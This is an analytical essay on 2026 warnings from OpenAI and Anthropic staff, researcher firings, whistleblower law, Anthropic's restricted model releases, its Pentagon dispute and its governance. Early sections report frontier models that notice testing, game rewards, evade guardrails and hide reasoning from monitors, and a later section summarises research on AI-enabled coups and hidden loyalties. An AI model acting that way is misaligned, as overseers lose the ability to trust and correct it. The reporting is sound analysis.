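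Two senior colleagues who stayed confirmed that the fear was real. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said, speaking in a personal capacity, that more senior employees tended to be more worried and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

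These statements are good evidence of what the staff believe but weaker evidence of the probability itself, since working on a model doesn't teach anyone how often civilisations survive such things. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 percent when asked about losing control of advanced AI. Most people in the field at the time had seen none of the systems that now alarm Anthropic's staff, and their answers were already close to Hubinger's.

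Insiders know most about how current models behave. Coxon described models that recognise when they are being tested and think about it, and called this a daily part of the work. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the July letter from more than 1,300 employees called for tools to deliberately slow down automated AI development. Both companies paused some training, but OpenAI told reporters in September that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

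On 24 November Axios published an account based on information from more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises technical complaints that reinforcement learning can teach a capable model to game its rewards and get around its guardrails, and that the strongest internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher, quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, expected that if models became smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

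Some of the sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic answered that a model can be dangerous even if only the company's own staff use it, and that it might accept delays or withhold models at its own expense. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic pointed to its delayed pretraining run.

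### Who controls the technology

Fewer witnesses have warned about the power of the companies themselves, and most who did had already left OpenAI. In April 2025 Hedley and nine other former employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's plan to move control of its technology from a nonprofit to a for-profit business. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker* quotes Hedley's worry about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created". OpenAI replied that any change would serve the public and that a successful business would help the nonprofit grow.

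Twelve former employees made a related argument in a court filing supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, they wrote that for-profit shareholders would have an incentive to race ahead and perhaps cut corners on safety. OpenAI's charter had promised that in some circumstances the company would stop competing with a safety-minded rival and help it instead. The former employees thought a shareholder-controlled company couldn't credibly keep that promise.

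This filing bears on the claim that a reputation for safety makes a company stronger. Its signatories said that OpenAI had used nonprofit control to recruit people worried about AI, some of whom turned down Google or Anthropic to join. One of them, the former researcher Todor Markov, called the charter a "smokescreen" for attracting and keeping idealistic staff. Remmelt had argued that a visible safety team helps with recruitment, and these former recruits described a similar effect on themselves. But they were describing a promise about governance, and didn't claim that safety research had made OpenAI powerful.

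Government use of AI raises a different worry about power. Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI during the controversy over its deal with the Pentagon, which Altman admitted "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as Gizmodo reports. Her statement also expressed deep respect for Altman and pride in her team's work, so her resignation is evidence of an objection to one deal rather than a general loss of trust.

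### How much weight the accounts can bear

People who resign in public are an unrepresentative group. Imagine a company with 1,000 employees, 100 of whom think it reckless. If 20 of the 100 resign and talk to reporters, the public will hear only from worried people, although 90 percent of employees disagree with them. The share of remaining staff who are worried will fall from 10 percent to about 8 percent. Some worried employees may also keep quiet because they think they can do more good inside, so their silence doesn't mean they trust the company.

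The July letter partly corrects for this because its signatories didn't have to resign to sign it. Glass.ai counted 373 safety staff, so unless it missed most of them, many of the 1,300 signatories must have had other jobs. Concern about speed therefore seems to extend beyond people whose careers depend on AI being dangerous. The letter doesn't show what share of all staff agreed with it, since people may decline to sign for many reasons.

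Shares give employees a financial interest in what they say. Critics think warnings of extinction advertise the power of the products, which would raise a company's valuation and invite rules that protect the leading firms. Coxon can answer this criticism better than most, because Anthropic employees must stay six months before they own their shares and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he accused that company of irresponsibility too.

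For most employees, the larger effect of owning shares is probably to discourage criticism. If someone owns 2 million dollars of stock, and speaking out has a one in ten chance of cutting its price by a fifth, the expected cost is 40,000 dollars, which a worried person might well accept. If the company can cancel the shares of anyone who criticises it, the cost rises to the full 2 million. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, faced a similar choice in 2024. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that he risked nearly 2 million dollars in shares by refusing to promise never to disparage the company. Risking that much money makes a speaker's warning more credible, though a sincere person can still be wrong.

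Because of confidentiality, the accounts lack details that would help readers assess them. Coxon and Hubinger didn't publish the test results behind their fears. Axios's two dozen sources spoke anonymously, so readers can't tell whether they saw separate problems or all heard about the same one.

Some agreement among staff is harder to explain away. Leike and Robinson worked at OpenAI in different roles and left more than two years apart, but both said that launches took priority over care. Their accounts weren't wholly independent, since Robinson knew about earlier resignations and called his own a cliché. But according to Achiam, Robinson hadn't arrived with fixed opinions about existential risk, so he reached a similar complaint from a different starting point. Achiam and Hubinger also admitted weaknesses at companies that still employed them. OpenAI's own tests support the staff on one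 point, because they showed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### The October firings

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that the company first said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. People familiar with the matter said OpenAI accused the researchers of passing the information to an outside safety organisation.

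Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in together with Redwood Research. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and never put this in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believed he was really fired because he had spent months warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think.

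Balesni had also worked on the investigation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. The three said in a joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

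Wang's case concerned access to an executive's email, which she said she had once needed for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove afterwards. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* adds that, by the researchers' account, she told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive message. The researchers also said they had coordinated with board members and top executives about their contact with outsiders.

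OpenAI said none of this had to do with raising concerns. It said the three had broken its policies more than once, that the breaches went beyond their work with the outside evaluators, and that its investigation had found a serious breach of trust that their letter left out. It also said it agreed with their recommendations and would go ahead with contracts for third-party evaluators. It didn't describe the alleged breaches, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

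Both accounts may be partly true. Someone can break a rule about sensitive material while doing an authorised job, and a manager may enforce the rule more strictly against a persistent critic. METR declined to comment on the firings. Without written findings, or evidence of how OpenAI treated people who made similar mistakes but had not criticised its safety work, outsiders can't tell whether it punished dissent.

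The firings may discourage other employees from speaking even if OpenAI was right. A researcher who doesn't know which conversation got Korbak fired can't know which conversations are safe, and the easiest response is to talk to outside evaluators less. Sayidali and colleagues describe an earlier case with the same problem. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

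### What the law protects

OpenAI's exit agreements were once the most obvious barrier to speaking. According to Markov's affidavit, departing staff in 2024 had to accept strict confidentiality terms or risk losing shares they had already earned. Markov says Altman first denied knowing about this, but documents with Altman's signature later came to light. Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements could penalise people who went to federal authorities. OpenAI said it had cancelled the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees in May 2024.

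Removing a contract term doesn't stop a company from firing a critic. Ordinary American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and a dangerous model may be legal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised this problem in an open letter in June 2024. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* quotes their argument that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

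California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, closes part of the gap. It protects employees who report a developer's activities, even otherwise legal ones, if they reasonably believe the activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Staff may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with the power to act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

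SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models, or a contractor hired to test them, may notice a danger first and still not be covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow coverage to late amendments. California's general whistleblower law still protects people outside that group who report suspected lawbreaking.

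Korbak's situation shows that an employee's legal protection can depend on whom they tell. If he warned managers about a catastrophic danger from losing the ability to monitor models, SB 53 might protect that warning. It does not protect talking to METR, which is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. If Korbak sued and showed that a protected warning had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway.

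European law protects more people. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has applied to reports of violations of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It covers contractors, shareholders, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. If someone suffers after making a protected report, the court presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify its actions. The directive protects going public only in limited cases, such as an imminent danger to the public. The report must concern a breach of the law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger can be a breach. A researcher employed in San Francisco may have trouble using these protections, because the directive works through the national laws of EU countries.

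A federal bill would cover American staff more widely. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would include former employees and independent contractors. It would protect reports of lawbreaking, of security weaknesses that could let a foreign entity steal the technology, and of a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November.

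Even this bill would do little for a former employee who shared Hedley's worry about a company's growing power, unless the company had broken a law or ignored a specific danger. The same is true of an employee who thinks, as Hitzig did, that a new way of making money will gradually change how a chatbot treats its users.

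## Whether safety measures have given developers more power

Page Hedley's worry about who controls AI is easier to check against public events than against employees' accounts. A safety measure could make a developer more powerful by letting it decide who may use a dangerous model, by producing rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or by making a government depend on the company. Evidence about each of these emerged in 2026, most of it concerning Anthropic.

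### Choosing who gets a model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It chose to restrict access to the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that no regulator made Anthropic restrict the release.

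The partners could look for security holes in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic gave them and the other participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and said it would later charge $25 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $125 per million written. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because it was giving away its own product. They also introduced some of the world's largest companies to the model. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks may have gained an advantage over security firms that Anthropic left out.

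In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and that each had to meet its security requirements. But it declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). So outsiders can't check whether Anthropic applied these criteria evenly or favoured good customers.

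The case for the restriction is that finding a flaw helps an attacker as much as a defender until someone repairs it. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and confirming and repairing them had become the slow part of the work. Releasing the model to everyone in April would have let attackers look for the same flaws while repairs were under way.

Some security experts thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. *Anthropic* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, reports that Marcus Hutchins, who helped stop the WannaCry cyberattack in 2017, was unimpressed that Anthropic had spent nearly $20,000 to find one flaw in a little-used operating system. The security company AISLE reproduced another of the model's discoveries with eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, including a very small one. One blogger called Glasswing regulatory capture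 disguised as self-restraint. But reproducing a known flaw is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, and the count of 10,000 flaws came after these criticisms.

The restriction gave Anthropic power only to the extent that the danger was real, because only then did it control something that many organisations badly needed. That danger would also have given Anthropic a good reason to be careful. If the sceptics were right, Anthropic had withheld little of value and gained mostly publicity.

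The exclusive access didn't last long. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that OpenAI announced a similar security programme, Daybreak, about a month after Glasswing began. Nine weeks after Glasswing's launch, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Fable 5 blocked many security tasks, so a small security firm outside the programme could use its general abilities but still lacked much of what Glasswing's partners had. In October Anthropic let qualifying security professionals apply for access at three levels. This greatly widened access, but Anthropic still decided who qualified.

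Confidentiality could also have given Anthropic control over what the public learned. Its agreements at first limited what partners could disclose about flaws they found. Anthropic said the partners had asked for this protection, and by May it had loosened the terms so that they could share findings with other companies, governments and the press.

### Konwinski's objection

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the response to these dangers is creating a "permissioned frontier", where a few private companies decide who may work with the best models and on what. The essay, which doesn't mention Glasswing, gives the example of an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers to users who seemed to be training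 competing AI systems.

Goldman (2026) describes what appears to be the same policy as a covert limit on using Fable 5 for AI research, and reports that Anthropic withdrew it a day after the model's release. Konwinski's main complaint is that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make", rather than that it chose badly. The restriction is a clearer case of self-serving control than Glasswing, because it fell on possible competitors and users couldn't tell when it applied to them. Criticism from researchers ended it quickly, which suggests that Anthropic's control depended partly on what its customers would tolerate.

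Konwinski wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a research commons where scientists could work with frontier models without joining a private developer. Konwinski thinks safety comes from many people finding and correcting mistakes, as it did in medicine and aviation. A commons would help with research that a company has no reason to fund, but it wouldn't remove the need to restrict a model like Mythos. Giving everyone such a model would also give it to attackers, so someone would still have to choose who could use it.

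That someone needn't be the company that sells the model. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with members from government and industry might eventually be the best organisation to run large security projects of this kind, but in October Anthropic was still running the access programme.

### Who would pay for the rules

A rule that makes models safer can also protect the companies that are already ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a required safety test costs $10 million per model. That is 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 20 percent for one that earns $50 million. Applying the rule only to the most capable models would lower this barrier but not remove it, because the smaller company would have to pay for the test just as its models became good enough to challenge the leaders.

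In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic calls for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, including itself, and says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear process set out in law. OpenAI, however, has argued that a federal evaluator shouldn't be able to block a release, according to MINT Research. Mills reports that both companies want a formal process for reviewing new models to replace the government's case-by-case decisions.

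Anthropic was more cautious about a bill that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar drafted in July. It would have required AI companies to manage the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and to alert the Commerce Department promptly to big jumps in capability. The government could have gone to court to block models that broke the rules. MINT Research, citing Punchbowl News, says Anthropic objected to giving the department a continuing power to seek such court orders. Anthropic wanted companies to publish information about risks, as some state laws already require.

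Some congressional staff thought Anthropic's version would burden startups with paperwork while denying the government up-to-date information. That is close to what the critics fear, a rule that burdens small companies and barely affects large ones. Anthropic said it wanted to make the bill stronger on catastrophic risk, and it may have had good reasons to prefer another procedure. But in June it had called for a fair legal process to block dangerous models, so one might have expected it to welcome a process that required the government to persuade a judge. The bill stalled, partly because Senator Maria Cantwell also had objections, so it hasn't protected anyone from competition.

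OpenAI has opposed some rules more directly. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, points to its efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes his complaint that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards governments hadn't yet required, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI's conduct is better evidence that it wants to avoid being bound by regulation than that it wants to use regulation to shut out rivals, since an audit requirement would burden those rivals too.

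### Which models the rules cover

Open-weight developers stand to lose the most from regulation modelled on what closed companies already do. Anthropic protects Fable 5 with classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests), keeps customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse, and can change its safeguards when someone gets round them. An open-weight developer can't do these things once people are running its model on their own computers. A law that required such safeguards of every model above a certain capability would in effect ban the strongest open-weight ones.

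Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a shared way to rate jailbreaks. It would score each technique on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. Anthropic has invited other developers to join. If the government adopted this rating system as a legal standard, companies that run their own models would have written it. But the first criterion makes a jailbreak less serious if weaker models, including open-weight ones, offer the same help. This might spare a leading developer from recalling a model, but it wouldn't by itself shut out smaller developers.

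In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Early reports said that it exempted open-weight models, so closed developers would accept a government review of up to 30 days while open-weight competitors could release at once. This would put closed developers at a disadvantage, the reverse of what critics of regulation feared. The administration was reportedly considering whether to include open-weight models.

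But the White House didn't publish the framework, and only a few leading companies that had signed up had seen it. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* criticises the secrecy and argues that open-weight models may pose the greatest risks. A company that knows the rules can plan its tests and release dates around them, while a newcomer has to guess. Publishing the framework would remove much of the leading developers' advantage here, which came from the government's secrecy.

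### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the American government's classified networks, and it had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. A dispute over the contract began in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

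On 27 February President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Hegseth formally labelled it a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. The label rested on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court.

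In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under one law. She ruled that the law, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system, didn't cover a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she also found a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

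On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. This law also covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought the law was concerned with "what Anthropic does, not why". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that they found no sign that the Pentagon was retaliating against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, because it had worked with the company through years of such advocacy.

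The dispute is evidence against the claim that safety measures strengthen developers, because Anthropic lost a customer over its safeguards, which also gave the government a legal ground for excluding it. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that the government could now treat any contractor as a risk for enforcing lawful limits that the government disliked. Seventeen former national security officials asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their view that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards at all.

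The case isn't over. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

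The dispute also shows that commercial success can give a company the power to refuse a government's terms. The Pentagon contract was worth about 0.02 percent of the more than 900 billion dollars at which investors reportedly valued Anthropic later in the year. A small supplier that depended on the contract might have had to accept the Pentagon's terms. People who approve of Anthropic's two limits will welcome this independence, but it would also let a rich company refuse terms that most voters supported. Elected lawmakers could settle the matter by passing legal limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would bind the Pentagon whatever its suppliers thought.

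The Pentagon can also turn to other AI companies. OpenAI has its own deal with the Pentagon, which Caitlin Kalinowski resigned over. One company's refusal therefore prevents a use of AI only if the others refuse too.

### The June access order

On Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using that model and Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

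The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and to show how to exploit one of them. Amazon was a Glasswing partner and, as Masnick and Gellis (2026) point out, one of Anthropic's biggest investors. Anthropic said that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government had given the company only verbal evidence, and warned that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

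The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also rejected more harmless coding requests. It also promised to give the government expanded access to some models and their safeguards before release, set aside computing power for government research, and create teams to work on shared priorities. Some of these commitments continued work the two were already doing. According to Fortune (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

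Anthropic worked with officials for weeks on an executive order about testing advanced AI, which Trump signed on 2 June. Ten days later, the government shut down Anthropic's best models at a few hours' notice. Whatever influence Anthropic had gained by helping on safety didn't prevent the shutdown.

The order also shows why restricted models can increase a government's power. Officials could cut off users around the world by writing to a single company, because Anthropic ran the model and could turn it off. They couldn't have done this to a model that people had already downloaded. A developer's ability to stop criminals from using its model also gives its government a way to decide who else may use the technology, including people in countries that had no say in the decision.

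Power can therefore move from companies to the state without becoming easier for voters to check. A secret testing framework and private negotiations over a model's release give companies and officials more influence than the public. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, defends public oversight by warning that the alternative is "private authoritarianism". His opponent in one exchange, Brendan McCord, fears that government control over the pace of AI would depend on discretion and secret evidence. The June order supports McCord's fear, but it also strengthens the case for the published legal rules that Carson wants.

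### Safeguards that would hinder a power grab

The most extreme form of entrenched power is a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, think that AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking could let a small group seize power with little human help. Their summary, Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try, even in established democracies.

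They identify three dangers. The leaders of an institution could make its AI workforce loyal only to themselves, or someone could build in a hidden loyalty that is hard to detect. A few people could also keep the most dangerous abilities for themselves. Most of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose have some counterpart in the events of 2026:

| Safeguard | Whose power grab it hinders | Difficulty |
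|---|---|---|
| Rules against misuse that also bind leaders | Company executives and officials | A government may exclude a supplier whose limits it dislikes |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Anyone who has tampered with a model, including its developer | Auditors need deep access to the company |
| Sharing the strongest models with several groups | Whoever would otherwise have sole use of them | More users mean more chances of theft or misuse |
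| Buying critical AI from several independent suppliers | A company that the state depends on | Officials can replace a supplier that refuses an order |

The last safeguard makes one kind of coup harder but may make another easier. If the military relied on a single company, that company's executives could threaten to withdraw their models at a critical moment. Having several suppliers weakens that threat, but it also weakens the effect of one supplier refusing to help officials do something unlawful. Rules that bind every supplier would be needed as well.

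Filters meant to stop criminals from misusing a model do little to limit the company that developed it. Anthropic can run the model behind Fable 5 without Fable's safeguards, as it does for Mythos 5, so those safeguards limit customers much more than they limit Anthropic. This matters for the dispute over safety staff, because a company may have very good protection against misuse by the public and almost none against misuse by its own executives.

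Restricted release falls between the two extremes. By June about 200 organisations could use Mythos Preview, so access was much less exclusive than if Anthropic had kept it internal. Stix and colleagues' *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a company using its strongest models only internally could acquire abilities usually associated with states, such as advanced cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that apply to states. The report adds that this could happen without any plot, if governments came to depend on a company's AI for critical operations. Critics of Glasswing therefore have a reason to prefer it to Anthropic not sharing the model at all.

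### How long a lead lasts

A developer's power over access to a model lasts only until someone else offers a similar one. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, and said some might release them without safeguards. Open-weight models were already close to Anthropic's public models. Claude Opus 4.8 was one of Anthropic's latest public models at the start of June. By early August the Chinese company DeepSeek had released an open-weight model that, according to Transformer, nearly matched it at a tiny fraction of the cost.

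A developer can't easily charge high prices for an old model or dictate how the world uses it when a rival can catch up within a year. By this measure, the power that Glasswing gave Anthropic isn't entrenched.

But a company can renew a short lead with each new model. Suppose open-weight models trail by six months and a developer produces a stronger restricted model every three months. Each model leads for only six months, but the developer's partners always have a better model than outsiders do. Partners that sell security services could use each lead to win customers, who might stay after outsiders caught up. The developer could also use its lead to shape standards that outlast any particular model.

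A short lead could also be enough for harm that happens quickly. Six months is little time to monopolise an industry, but it might be enough for a group to seize power if it alone controlled AI far better than anyone else's at hacking and strategy. The evidence from open-weight models is therefore more reassuring about markets than about coups. It would be less reassuring if AI began to speed up its own development and the leaders extended their lead.

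Governments could also lengthen the lead. Transformer reports that the Trump administration considered sanctioning Chinese companies that make open-source AI, then backed off after objections from Silicon Valley. Sanctions that kept those models off the American market would have protected closed developers from some of their cheapest competitors, whether or not the developers had asked for them.

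## Ownership, boards and reporting lines inside the companies

Filters do little to restrain a developer's own executives, so the main check on executives inside the company is whoever can overrule or dismiss them. In most companies, shareholders elect the directors who hold that power. Shareholders mostly want higher profits, so OpenAI and Anthropic have each given some of the shareholders' usual powers to a body with a public mission.

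### What a public benefit corporation must do

Both companies are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, states the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's directors must also consider the people its conduct materially affects.

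Public benefit corporation status mainly permits directors to consider more than shareholders' financial interests. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong owner, they would have had to sell, because he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other factors. Anthropic's directors can likewise delay a profitable model without breaching their duty to shareholders.

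Directors have much less to fear from releasing a risky model than from delaying it. In Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose, and courts will usually accept any informed, disinterested decision that a sensible person might have made. A board that carefully discussed the danger before releasing the model would probably have met its duty.

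Owners can also drop public benefit corporation status, as Musk's xAI did in 2024. No public benefit corporation of Anthropic's size had sold shares to the public before. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) put Anthropic's expected value at more than $1.4 trillion, 30 times that of the next largest public benefit corporation on the stock market, the software maker Veeva Systems. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told Boston 25 News that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

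### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 so that somebody would enforce the company's purpose. The trust has places for five trustees, who own no Anthropic stock, and it elects a majority of the company's board. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have the right incentives when a decision could have consequences far beyond the company. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026), a newsletter article by a journalist and an AI co-author, reports that the trustees choose new trustees themselves and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

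*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees in office in October: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz, on the blog thezvi, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees would probably need advice to settle a technical dispute about a model, and most of the people who know the model work for Anthropic.

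Anthropic added a second special share, for its founders, when it went public in November. It now has five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and staff | 49.9 percent of ordinary votes, split among all holders | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent of ordinary votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
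| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders vote among themselves on how to use their share, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four of the seven can decide. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes split the way the Class A votes do. The founders also own Class A shares, which give each of them 1.6 percent of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Including the votes from their share, the seven together have about 61 percent.

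### Who would win a dispute over a release

If Anthropic's trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release and the founders wanted to launch it, the trustees couldn't forbid the launch. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's filing gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (NDTV Profit) explains that they also can't dismiss Amodei, the chief executive. They can advise the board and change some of its members.

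If all four of the trust's directors oppose the launch, they outvote the three the founders elect. The board can then order managers to stop, and can replace Amodei if he refuses. But directors have to use their own judgement, and one of the four might side with the founders. The trustees can freely remove and replace three of the four. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, they can't appoint or remove the fourth without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

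The trustees can therefore count on three votes and the founders on three, and the remaining director decides. Neither side can install or remove that director alone. Although the trust elects "a majority of the board", the trustees can stop a launch that the founders unanimously support only by persuading this director, whom the founders' committee has accepted.

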